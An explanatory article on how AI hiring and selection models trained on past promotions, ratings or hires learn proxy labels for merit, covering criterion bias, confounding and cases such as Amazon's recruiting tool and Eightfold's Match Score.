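# Proxy labels for merit in AI trained on past success

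## How a model learns from a record of success

A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for a quality nobody recorded. The term comes from machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Proxy labels matter most where such a system helps to choose which applicants to interview, which patients to enrol in a care programme, or which research to fund. An employer, for instance, wants to know who will do a job well. Its files don't record this directly, but they do contain promotions, performance ratings, pay and length of service, so a model that screens applicants often learns from one of those instead. The model may then pick out people who are good at the work, but it may also pick out people who resemble those who got ahead in the past, for whatever reason, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

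### From labelled examples to a ranking

The usual method is supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples already labeled with the answer. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a spam filter. People label many e-mails as spam or not spam. The computer finds which characteristics correlate with the labels, such as a phrase about weight-loss pills or a certain sending address, and these correlations make up the model. The model then predicts whether a new, unlabeled e-mail is spam.

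A screening model for job applicants works the same way. Take a firm with 1,000 people on its books who joined at least five years ago. For each person *i* the firm has a list of features, Xᵢ: whatever stood on the résumé at the time of application, such as degrees, previous employers and years of experience. It also has a label, Yᵢ, which it sets to 1 ("good") if the person won a promotion within five years and to 0 if not. Training is a search through a family of formulas for the one whose outputs come closest, on average, to the labels:

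f̂ = the f that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Here n is the number of people in the file and ℓ, the loss, is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. With the penalties in common use, and enough data, the result approximates a conditional probability:

f̂(x) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X = x)

An applicant's score is roughly the share of past employees with the same features who were promoted in time. The firm sorts its applicants by score and picks a cut-off. For example, it might interview everyone who scores above 0.30, or the top fifty.

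The output can take other forms. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring screens built on large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text), lists a pass/fail verdict, a mark out of 5 or 10, a mark out of 100, and a choice between two résumés. The form affects how much the output reflects an applicant's qualifications. When the researchers altered three qualifications on a résumé, the marks out of 100 changed most and the pass/fail verdicts least. A firm that uses an off-the-shelf language model may do no training itself. Its files then contain no label to inspect, and the standard for judging applicants comes from the instructions and what the model learned earlier.

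Suppose the firm's model uses only one feature, whether the person once worked there as an intern. Of the 1,000 employees, 200 were former interns, and 90 of them were promoted within five years. Of the other 800, 160 were promoted in that time. The model therefore gives former interns a score of 90/200 = 0.45 and everyone else 160/800 = 0.20. With the cut-off at 0.30, every former intern gets an interview and nobody else does.

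Two explanations fit those numbers. The interns may have learned the work early and do it better, or they may do it no better than anyone else but had already met the managers who decide on promotions. The features and labels are the same in both cases, so the scores and interviews are too. Neither a better formula nor more data would show which explanation is true. With 100,000 employees, the firm would only know the 0.45 and 0.20 more precisely. To tell the explanations apart, it needs some fact about the work itself from outside X and Y.

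### Target, label and learned criterion

The target, written Y\*, is what the firm wants to know about an applicant. In a selection task the target is merit, meaning how well a candidate would do what the selection is for, if chosen and given ordinary support. (In other tasks the target may have nothing to do with merit; in health care it may be how ill a patient is.) Merit is hard to record partly because it is a fact about what would happen under those conditions. Nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done, and a new employee left without help or equipment may never show how well they would have done with ordinary support.

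The label, Y, is promotion within five years. It is a proxy label because the firm uses it in place of a target that its records lack. A spam label more or less matches its target, because people roughly agree about which messages are spam, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, and the person who opens an e-mail is a decent judge of whether it is junk. No one has comparable authority over how good an employee is. Even promotion, which seems like a hard fact, depends on how the firm keeps its records. Someone who left after three years for a better post elsewhere counts as a 0 unless the firm removes leavers from the file. The people the firm turned away have no label at all, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

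The learned criterion is the rule the trained model actually uses to rank candidates. In the example, that rule is to rank former interns first. Nobody at the firm wrote it, and the firm's staff may not know it exists. A manager who says the system finds talent is describing the target, not the learned criterion. The rule is easy to identify when the model uses one feature, but harder in commercial systems, which combine hundreds.

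None of this means that a label has to equal merit before a firm can use it. The firm needs only the order to come out right. For any two sets of features x and x′, that requires

P(Y = 1 | x) > P(Y = 1 | x′) exactly when E[Y\* | x] > E[Y\* | x′],

where E[Y\* | x] is the average merit of candidates with features x. A rather crude label can pass this test. If the firm awarded half its promotions by merit and half by lottery, all the scores would move towards the average, but with enough data the applicants would stay in the same order. The trouble starts when something other than merit affects promotion and also leaves a trace in the résumé, as acquaintance with the managers does in the second story about the interns. Training has no means of separating that trace from ability.

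The standard check on a trained model is to test it on data left out of training. A careful firm would, for example, hold out 200 employees, score them, and see whether the high scorers were promoted. A good result means that the model predicts promotion (Y) for employees it wasn't trained on. It is evidence that the model predicts merit (Y\*) only if there is some further reason to think that promotion and merit go together.

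Firms use such labels mostly because they already have them. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined practitioner building a screening tool for a client. She has to turn "best" into something measurable, so she asks what the client values, but she ends up using whatever data the client has, which at many companies is not much. Raghavan and colleagues are sympathetic because they think it is impossible even to define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one. Promotions and ratings also carry real information, since they usually come from people who have watched the employee work. Vendors and advocates add that subjective evaluations and skewed samples are at least as common in human hiring. This is a reasonable argument against simply handing the job back to recruiters, but it doesn't show what a given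 model has learned.

### The criterion problem

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before computers were used to fit models. Industrial psychology developed in the early 1900s from the idea that tests could reveal a worker's abilities. The US government used such tests on soldiers in both world wars, as Raghavan and colleagues recount, and industry adopted them widely afterwards. To show that a test worked, psychologists compared people's scores with a later measure of their success on the job, called the criterion. US regulators still accept this kind of evidence. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures of 1978, an employer can defend a test by showing its "criterion validity", meaning that scores correlate with a meaningful outcome such as sales.

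But the criterion itself also has to be justified. Supervisors' ratings may agree with a test because a confident manner raises scores on both. Sales figures depend on the territory as well as the seller. Personnel psychologists came to call this the criterion problem, and they distinguished deficiency, where a criterion leaves out part of what matters, from contamination, where it includes something unrelated to the job.

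Raghavan and colleagues observe that psychologists traditionally designed a test from research on which traits go with good work, whereas a machine-learning system looks for the relationships itself. A bad criterion therefore mainly spoiled the check on whether a traditional test worked, because the test itself had some independent rationale. A machine-learning model has no other guide to what counts as good work, so the criterion's faults distort the model as well as the check on it.

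Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst brought the problem to the study of data mining in 2016, in an article about how algorithms can discriminate without anyone intending it. They call the outcome that a system learns to predict the "target variable", which corresponds to the label Y, not the target Y\*. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius's summary, they argue that defining this variable sometimes means inventing it. A company could define a good employee as the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. Suppose it chooses punctuality. If poorer employees live further from the city centre, traffic and unreliable trains will make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are also poorer on average, then even without any prejudice on the company's part, the label will count against them, including where they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

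In the 1980s, a British medical school that received far more applications than it had places built a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as training data. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. Its training label recorded whether the selectors had admitted an applicant and did not measure how good a doctor each student became.

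Barocas and Selbst wrote about harm to legally protected groups, and most later work on hiring algorithms has kept that focus. The criterion problem is wider, because a label can also misrepresent the relative merit of two candidates of the same sex, race and class. A model that selects from every group at the same rate can still choose the wrong people within each group.

### What hiring vendors train on

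Vendors keep their models and their clients' data private, so how common the practice is remains difficult to find out. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the public websites, white papers and webinars of 18 companies that sold algorithmic screening tools, mostly questionnaires, video interviews and games. Eight built their tools on data about a client's past and current employees. For this kind of tool, existing staff take the assessment, and the vendor links their results to their work records. Vendors generally let the client choose which outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or length of stay. One vendor, Good & Co., advertised a way to "[r]eplicate your top performers". Most vendors gave little indication of whether or how they had validated their products. These findings come from marketing material that is seven years old, and what the companies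 did in private may have been better or worse.

Eightfold AI, a Californian company, offers a more recent and more detailed case. Its Match Score rates a candidate's fit for a particular position from 0 to 5 in half points. *AI-powered talent matching*, an undated post by one of the company's engineers, describes how the score is produced. The system converts skills, job titles and employers into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar items are close together (Google is very close to Microsoft and far from KFC). It can also compare the applicant with a handful of "successful" past or internal hires. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidate and position with known outcomes, combines hundreds of such features into a prediction.

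In that post, "success" covers both thriving in a job and securing one, which are different outcomes. The engineer lists as training data who applied, who advanced, who was hired and who "thrived in similar roles", but then says the candidates who should rank high are those likely to "engage and succeed at securing the job". The engineer does not explain how the company measures thriving or how much weight it has. Promotion, the label in the running example, at least comes after the firm has seen someone work, whereas an interview or an offer comes before.

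The company's own accuracy test uses the earlier kind of outcome. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), all at Eightfold, compared Match Score with general-purpose language models on roughly 10,000 real candidate–job pairs from 2023 and 2024. A candidate counted as successful after, for instance, an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Match Score reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best language models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn successful candidate above a randomly drawn unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is guessing. The gap is substantial, though Match Score had been trained on hiring data and the language models had not. The test measures how well a model predicts employers' choices. If recruiters saw the scores when they made those choices, part of the agreement may exist because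 the scores influenced them.

In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court over its applicant scores. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that the company scores applicants on their supposed "likelihood of success" using data they cannot see or correct, some of it from social media and other outside sources. It also alleges that employers typically review only the highly ranked applicants and often discard the rest before any person has looked at them. Kistler, who reports some 19 years in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. The legal claim is about disclosure, so the court does not have to decide whether the score measures merit. A 1970 federal law gives people the right to see and dispute the reports that credit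 bureaus and background checkers compile on them, and the plaintiffs want the same right over an applicant's score.

In *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026), an Eightfold spokesperson calls the allegations "without merit" and says the tool runs on data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide, and does not scrape social media. Neither side disputes that the 0-to-5 score exists, but Eightfold maintains on its page about the matching model that the score does not replace human decisions and that recruiters can hire anyone they choose.

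The case has since moved to the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold asked that court in April to dismiss it. On 9 July, MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarised a further brief in which the company argued that it makes software and is not a consumer reporting agency, the kind of business the 1970 law regulates. On 1 October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still treated that question as undecided.

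## What a success label measures and what it leaves out

Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that their fellow psychologists insisted on validating tests but had given little thought to the criteria used to validate them. They classified the ways a criterion can go wrong, and an adapted version of their list is still in use. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists deficiency (something relevant is left out), contamination (something irrelevant is let in), distortion (the right elements have the wrong weights) and unequal scale units, as when the step from 2 to 3 on a rating form means more than the step from 4 to 5.

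### Splitting a label into parts

For a label that a model learns from, the two main faults can be written as sums. Split the target into a part that the label covers, C, and a part that is missing from it, M:

Y\* = C + M

The label then consists of the covered part plus two things that don't belong to the target:

Y = C + K + ε

K is contamination, meaning anything unrelated to the job that pushes the label up or down systematically. ε is random error, which averages zero whatever the person's features. *Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter, counts random error as a form of contamination, but it helps to keep them apart because they respond differently to more data. Averaged over everyone with features x, the gap between label and target is

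E[Y | x] − E[Y\* | x] = E[K | x] − E[M | x]

The random error has dropped out. Contamination and deficiency are still there, and no number of extra employees in the file will remove them.

Suppose a firm wants salespeople who close deals and train junior colleagues, and cares equally about both. Its former interns average 60 points for closing and 10 for training, a total of 70. Its other recruits average 50 and 30, a total of 80. The label is a sales score, which covers closing but not training. Managers also tend to give former interns the richer territories, which adds 5 points to their scores, so they average 65 on the label while the others average 50. If random error gives individual scores a standard deviation of 20, this 15-point gap has a standard error of about 5.7 with 25 people in each group and about 0.6 with 2,500. The larger sample makes the firm almost certain that former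 interns are 15 points better, even though they are 10 points worse on closing and training combined.

Neither fault has to change the ranking. If the firm assigned territories at random, K would average the same in both groups and cancel out. Leaving out training skill does no harm either if good closers tend to be good trainers, because closing skill then predicts training skill. Deficiency does the most damage when people who do well on the measured part tend to do badly on the missing part, as in this example.

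### Ratings, tenure, sales, pay and promotion

Supervisors' ratings have an advantage over simple counts because they can cover almost anything a supervisor notices about a job, but they leave out whatever happens when the supervisor isn't looking. They also reflect how much the supervisor likes the employee, expectations about the employee's qualifications, and whether the two share an ethnicity, all of which SIOP lists as known influences. A supervisor who hears that someone scored highest on the entrance test may rate that person higher because of it, and the test will then seem to predict performance better than it does.

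*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at 0.65 on average (0.57 for managerial jobs, 0.68 for others). Collecting more ratings of each person can reduce the error from such disagreement. With k = 3 supervisors and r = 0.65, the standard formula, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives their average rating a reliability of about 0.85. But averaging does not remove biases the supervisors share, such as favoring people who flatter them. *Reliability of Supervisor Ratings*, by Jackson and colleagues, gives a less favorable estimate from two samples of several hundred employees each. Effects tied to the rater explained over 49% of the variance in ratings, and a general factor explained over 27%. Some of the rater's share may be real information, since two supervisors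 can see different sides of the same person's work, but a model trained on one rating per employee cannot separate that information from error.

The sales records of 131 American firms, analysed in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019), provide good evidence for the other four labels.

Tenure doesn't measure how well people worked, and it also depends on whatever kept them at the firm or drew them away. Benson and colleagues compared salespeople with the same sales and the same rank in their team, some of whom had outsold a teammate who got promoted. A year later, those who had were 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm. A model trained on length of stay would count many of these strong sellers as failures.

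Sales figures leave out the profit on each deal and any help a seller gives colleagues without sharing the credit. They also reflect the seller's market, because firms typically assign each seller a territory, a set of products or a type of client. Within the same firm and month, a seller at the 75th percentile brought in about 11.5 times as much revenue as one at the 25th. Skill seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

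Pay is an imperfect summary of what someone is worth to a firm. Commissions can arrive long after the work that earned them, for instance when a client renews an old contract, and salaries may still reflect what people negotiated when they joined. Pay also leaves out work that earns nothing extra, such as showing a new colleague how things are done.

Promotion requires a vacancy, an offer from the firm and a candidate willing to accept it. In the same records, being a team's top seller raised the monthly chance of promotion by 0.66 percentage points, against a base rate of 0.23%, even after allowing for how much the person sold. Someone with weak teammates therefore had better odds than an equally productive seller with strong ones. A yes-or-no promotion label also leaves out all differences among the people who were promoted and among those who weren't.

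### Where past decisions enter

So far the label has been a finished number with faults in it. Past decisions also affect whose outcomes end up in the file and what those outcomes are. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, set this out as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has five elements: the features X that a model can use; other information Z that people had when they decided but the model lacks, such as how an applicant came across in an interview; the past decision D; the target Y\*; and the label Y. The main arrows are

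X → D and Z → D  
D → Y\* and D → Y  
Y\* → Y

X and Z are also linked to the target and the label, but the direction of these links varies. For example, experience may make someone better at a job, whereas a disease produces the test results in a patient's record.

Guerdan and colleagues use the diagram to locate five sources of what they call target variable bias. One source, outcome measurement error, occurs on the last arrow, from target to label, and includes both deficiency and contamination. It can arise in any task, even one where the decision does not affect the outcome, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal.

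The other four arise only where decisions affect outcomes, as they do in hiring. Intervention effects occur when the decision itself changes the result. For example, enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their medical costs while improving their health, so a label based on cost diverges from a target based on health. Selective labels occur because a rejection leaves no outcome to record. Selection bias arises because X or Z influenced those earlier decisions, which makes some kinds of people scarce in the data. Confounding, in the paper's sense, occurs when something in Z affected both the decision and the outcome. A recruiter might hire someone with a thin résumé because of a brilliant interview, and the model, which has only the résumé, would then link the thin résumé to the good work that followed.

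An employer could fix one of these problems and still have the others. Even a perfect measure of staff performance would cover only the people the employer hired. The link between the target, Y\*, and the label is also the hardest to check, because the usual test on held-out employees doesn't measure Y\*. Every model still relies on some assumption about that link. The paper lists five published methods for combining human and machine judgment that assume the label and the target are the same.

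### The label that happens to exist

The imagined practitioner in Raghavan and colleagues' paper ended up using whatever data her client had. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a real case in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads.

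Staff agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, meaning someone that particular dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the team turned to credit scores. It had these for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476 to 525. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the team defined a good lead as one with a score above 500. Each step was reasonable on its own, but together they replaced the question of whom a particular dealer would finance with the question of whether a person's score was above 500. The models did little better than chance on people near that threshold, and the company halted the project. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, and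 no longer about which leads were good for which dealers.

That example comes from one project at one company, but Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found the same habit of working from the data at hand when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care for *Measurement as Bricolage*. One of them, on a university admissions project, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that label before. The interviewees relaxed their standards for whether a label measured the right thing, especially when a better one would have cost more or complicated the software. Several were much stricter about accuracy, probably because, unlike validity, it can be given as a single number. One would not go ahead with a project unless the AUC reached 0.7. The compromises on validity weren't always careless. A developer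 of a maths tutoring platform decided against collecting more test scores because the tests would have taken time from lessons and the model's mistakes had little consequence.

Success labels matter much more in medicine. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined ten recent papers on tools to support doctors' decisions. In three, the developers used a label they knew didn't match the clinical goal, because the available data didn't allow a better one. One tool was supposed to find the best treatment for lower back pain. Its data showed which treatments patients had been referred to, but not whether those treatments had worked, so it learned to predict referrals. The abstract of the tool's paper still used the phrase "suggesting optimal treatments".

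### Promoting the best seller

In a satirical 1969 book, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed that people in a hierarchy rise until they reach a job they can't do. Benson and colleagues tested a more careful version of this "Peter Principle", the idea that firms promote the workers who excel in their present job over those who would make the best managers. Their test concerns deficiency, since success at selling may leave out most of what a manager needs.

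The records came from a company whose software calculates sales commissions. They cover 38,843 salespeople between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. (The published article covers 131 firms; a 2018 working paper with the same title used 214.) Sales predicted promotion. Someone who sold twice as much as a colleague in the same firm and month was 0.074 percentage points more likely to be promoted that month, a difference equal to 32% of the base rate.

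Managerial performance is harder to measure, because a manager who takes over a strong team will have strong figures. The economists therefore estimated each manager's "value added" with a regression:

log(sales of worker i under manager m in month t) = worker effect + manager effect + firm-and-month effect + length of service + error

The worker effect accounts for how good each seller is in general, and the firm-and-month effect accounts for booms and slumps. The manager effect depends on people who worked under more than one manager. If they sell more than their own average under a certain manager, that manager has high value added.

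Among 1,039 promoted managers with the necessary data, doubling a manager's earlier sales was associated with a fall of about 6% in each subordinate's sales. Taken alone, this is weak evidence because it is significant only at the 10% level, though the result is slightly stronger for managers who took over a team other than their own. It also covers only people the firms promoted. Mediocre sellers who became managers had probably impressed someone in another way, so the comparison may make mediocre sellers as a group look like better managers than they would be.

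To get round this, Benson and colleagues looked for people who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many people that month. They used the firm's promotion rate, leaving out the person and his or her teammates, as an instrument, meaning something that changes a person's chance of promotion but is not otherwise connected with how well that person would manage. Among these borderline cases, the average value added, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.50 for the top third of sellers, −0.02 for the middle third and +0.62 for the bottom third. Compared with sales under their firm's average manager, subordinates sold roughly 40% less under managers from the top third and 85% more under those from the bottom third. The figure for the bottom third is imprecise, and its 95% interval just includes zero, but the difference between the three groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

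If each firm had promoted the team member with the best predicted value added, subordinates' sales would have been about 30% higher. The firms did slightly worse than if they had picked a team member at random. These two estimates require stronger assumptions about how sales and other traits relate to managing. Sellers with more experience of sharing deals with colleagues were less likely to be promoted but seemed to make better managers. The second finding was no longer statistically significant when the economists looked only at borderline cases.

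Value added is itself a proxy. Former top sellers might have been better at recruiting or keeping staff, but the data showed no sign of it. They might also have been better at things the data didn't cover, such as dividing up a budget.

Benson and colleagues warn that these findings don't prove the firms were making a mistake. The prospect of promotion gives the whole sales force a reason to work hard, and a rule based on sales is hard to manipulate and looks fair. Some people left after a colleague they had outsold was promoted, which suggests that breaking the rule hurts the firm. Firms also seemed to understand the tradeoff. They gave sales less weight in promotions where managers ran larger teams, so that a bad manager did more harm, and where commissions and bonuses already made up more of people's pay. On this view, firms give up the 30% in return for extra effort, which would have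 to be worth at least that much to justify the rule.

The extra effort salespeople make to win promotion may well justify promoting top sellers, but it doesn't justify using those promotions to train a model to select managers. If anything, it makes the label worse, because the more a firm uses promotion to reward selling, the less its promotions indicate about managing ability. A model that screened outside applicants for management jobs would copy the preference for top sellers, but the firm would get none of the extra effort, because those applicants don't work there yet.

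### Whether merit exists apart from the employer's choice

An employer could reply that the only standard for a good employee is the one the firm chooses. If the firm chose to reward sales, the top seller would be the best employee by definition, and the label couldn't be wrong.

Part of this is right. No data can tell a firm how much to value training juniors against closing deals. In the earlier example, put a weight of w on closing and 1 − w on training. The former interns come out ahead when

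60w + 10(1 − w) > 50w + 30(1 − w)

which works out at w > 2/3. A firm that cares more than twice as much about closing as about training should prefer the interns, and the absence of training from its label won't change the order. How deficient a label is therefore depends on what the employer wants.

A firm can decide what a job is for, but not how well someone would do it. Sales managers in the promotion study earned commission on their teams' results, so their firms presumably wanted managers who would raise those results. Value added measures how much a manager raises them, and by that standard the firms often promoted the wrong person, even if their promotions encouraged more effort elsewhere.

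Rewards would be a strange definition of merit in any case, because they conflict. The same seller can bring in the most revenue, get a middling rating and miss a promotion because no post is open. Two supervisors' ratings correlate at only 0.65, so an employee's merit would change when her supervisor did. Weighting the rewards differently wouldn't turn the interns' five points for better territories into merit. The firm assigns territories and applicants don't bring their own, so this would hold even if the firm announced that it values people with good territories.

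## When success reflects opportunity

Employers hand out many advantages besides good territories, such as mentors, training, well-known clients and a second chance after a bad year. Someone who gets more of these will tend to have a better record than an equally able colleague. If employers give them more often to people with a certain background, that background will predict success, and a model trained on the records will rank people with that background too high.

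### The sponsor example

Imagine a firm that has hired 1,000 graduates from each of two schools, Northgate and Southgate. The two groups are equally good at the work. Some graduates find a senior sponsor, meaning a manager who argues for them when promotions come up. Many of the firm's managers went to Northgate themselves, and 60% of its graduates get a sponsor, against 20% of Southgate's. The chance of promotion is 50% with a sponsor and 10% without one, whichever school the person attended. The promotion rates are therefore

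Northgate: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34  
Southgate: 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18

Sponsors account for the whole gap of 16 points, which is the difference in access multiplied by the difference a sponsor makes:

(0.60 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.16

It would vanish if the two schools' graduates found sponsors equally often, or if sponsors had no influence on promotion.

A screening model can use an applicant's school but not their sponsor, because applicants don't have sponsors yet. It scores Northgate applicants at 0.34 and Southgate applicants at 0.18. If the firm interviews everyone above 0.30, as in the intern example, it will interview every Northgate applicant and nobody from Southgate. The usual check on held-out employees won't show anything wrong.

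This is confounding, where a factor affects the label and is also linked to the candidates' features, so the features seem to predict merit when they don't. Sponsorship is a confounder here because the firm is asking whether Northgate graduates are better at the work. If the firm asked instead whether going to Northgate helps a person's career at the firm, the answer would be yes, and a statistician would call sponsorship a mediator, a step on the way from school to promotion.

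If the firm kept a record of who had a sponsor, it could compare like with like. The standard method works out each school's promotion rate separately for people with and without sponsors, then averages the two using the same weights for both schools:

Σₛ P(Y = 1 | school, s) × P(s)

Here s indicates whether a person had a sponsor, and P(s) is the share of all 2,000 graduates with that value of s, which is 40% with a sponsor and 60% without. Both schools come out at 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.26, so the false difference between them disappears.

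Few firms keep such a record, and the method can mislead if sponsors look for talent. Suppose half of each school's graduates are very able and sponsors always take the very able first. Northgate's 600 sponsored graduates then include all 500 of its very able people, while Southgate's 200 are all very able. Southgate looks better both among graduates with sponsors (100% very able against 83%) and among those without (300 of 800 against none of 400), even though the schools are equal. To correct for sponsorship, a firm has to know how people got their sponsors as well as who had one.

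### How someone would have done

Merit is a counterfactual, since it concerns how someone would do with ordinary support. Write Wᵢ(s) for how well person *i* would work, if hired, with support s. Merit is then

Y\*ᵢ = Wᵢ(s₀)

where s₀ is ordinary support, the same for everybody. The firm's records hold, at best, Wᵢ(Sᵢ), how well the person worked with the support they happened to get. Even a flawless measure of everyone's work would therefore differ from merit wherever support was unequal.

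An employer has to decide what conditions count as ordinary, and the decision can change who ranks first. Suppose one applicant would score 70 with an hour of coaching a week and 50 without it, while another would score 65 with the coaching and 60 without it. A firm should prefer the first applicant if it coaches all its recruits and the second if it coaches none.

The philosopher Eran Tal uses the term "target specification bias" for the gap between what happened and what decision makers want to know. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) illustrates it with a project from 1995. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, helped build models to show which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit and which it could treat at home. The label was whether the patient died. His neural network predicted this well, with an AUC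 of 0.86, but a second model, trained on the same data and with rules people could read, contained the strange rule that having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

The model's rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the data. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatics low priority for the care that was saving them. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all of them got the same care, but the records, though accurate, were of deaths under unequal care.

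The hospital gave help to the patients in most danger, whereas in the sponsor example help went to the people with the best connections. In both cases, the records make those who got help look better than they would have without it. As a result, the hospital's model underestimated a danger and the firm's model overestimates a school.

A model of this kind is only meant to predict what happens, so an insurer can use Caruana's model as it stands to estimate how many pneumonia patients will die under the usual care. But a doctor who sends an asthmatic home because of the score changes the care on which the score depended. Tal points out that more data from the same hospital won't help, and that a close match between predictions and labels can even be a bad sign if the labels come from conditions very different from those the doctor has in mind.

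Tal's remedy comes from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can supply. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the remaining uncertainty when they report its accuracy. An employer could likewise estimate a sponsor's effect on promotion and report the remaining uncertainty. It could also assign some sponsors by lottery to get cleaner data, whereas the hospital could not defensibly withhold intensive care from asthmatics for that purpose.

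### Labels that make themselves true

In the example, sponsors changed who got promoted but not how well anyone worked. Other kinds of help improve the work itself, which makes the record even harder to interpret.

Suppose a firm randomly marks 100 of its 500 new recruits as high-flyers, but its managers believe that somebody chose them carefully. The high-flyers go on a leadership course and get the most demanding projects. Five years later, the firm has promoted 40 of them and 40 of the other 400, so high-flyers were promoted at four times the rate of the others. If the course was any good, they are also better at their jobs by now, and a fair test of their work would show it. The mark was still useless for deciding whom the firm should have picked, because it was random. If managers had instead given the mark mostly to Northgate graduates, a model trained on the promotions would learn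 to prefer Northgate graduates. If the firm then used the model's scores to choose who takes the course, later promotion records would seem to confirm those scores.

Many large employers do something like this every year. In a "Nine Box" review, managers rate each subordinate from 1 to 3 on both performance (what the person has achieved) and potential (what the person might achieve later). Benson, Li and Shue, who also studied the promotion of salespeople, obtained the 2011–2015 ratings of 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Their paper *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2022) reports that firms often use potential ratings to decide who gets scarce development opportunities. At this chain, managers with a vacancy often asked the personnel department for a list of people with strong ratings.

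Promotion rates differed greatly with the potential rating. Among men with the top performance rating, the chain promoted 35% of those rated highest for potential each year and 8% of those rated lowest, according to Benson, Li and Shue's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025). For women, the figures were 33% and 6%. Employees with middling ratings for both performance and potential were promoted about twice as often as top performers whose managers saw little potential in them.

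Some of this is foresight. Employees with high potential ratings were rated 0.17 points higher on the three-point performance scale a year later than colleagues whose current performance was the same. Part of that lead may come from the opportunities the potential rating brought, but Benson and colleagues estimate that if the chain ignored potential, the people it promoted would perform worse on average.

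Women's potential ratings were also lower than their work seemed to justify. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. About 11.0% of women were promoted each year, compared with 12.6% of men. Differences in potential ratings account for roughly half of that gap, or a third after controlling for performance, demographics and location. If managers had forecast accurately, men and women with the same ratings should have done equally well the next year. The women did slightly better, by about 0.03 points, but managers again gave them lower potential ratings.

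A difference of 0.03 points is small, and managers might have been generous when they rated women's performance. Benson and colleagues could check this for 1,062 workers who had sales figures as well as ratings. The women in this group sold more relative to their targets than the men and had higher performance ratings, but they had lower potential ratings. Family leave doesn't explain the pattern either. It would justify the gap in potential only if managers expected women to take about four more months of leave than men, and the actual difference was 0.05 months a year.

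One cause seems to have been the risk that employees would quit. After the chain passed them over for promotion, men were 32% more likely than usual to quit, compared with 12% for women. Managers gave higher potential ratings to people they thought might leave, although the risk of leaving had almost no relation to later performance. This explains only 12 to 14% of the gap in potential ratings. Stereotypes may explain more, since the gap was larger in counties where fewer women held management jobs, but that correlation could have other causes. These findings also come from a single company. Still, a model trained on its promotions would learn from a record in which potential ratings partly reflected who managers thought might quit.

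### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a hiring model that learned to prefer men is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. It scored applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) describes the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with it. Amazon created about 500 models for particular jobs and places, which learned to recognize some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not rule out bias through other terms.

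Dastin reports that Amazon's models learned from résumés submitted to the company over ten years, most of them from men. Other accounts often say the data came from existing staff. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, wrote at the time that the software learned from the résumés of Amazon's engineers. Dastin doesn't say what outcome, if any, was attached to each résumé, such as an interview, a job offer or a good review later.

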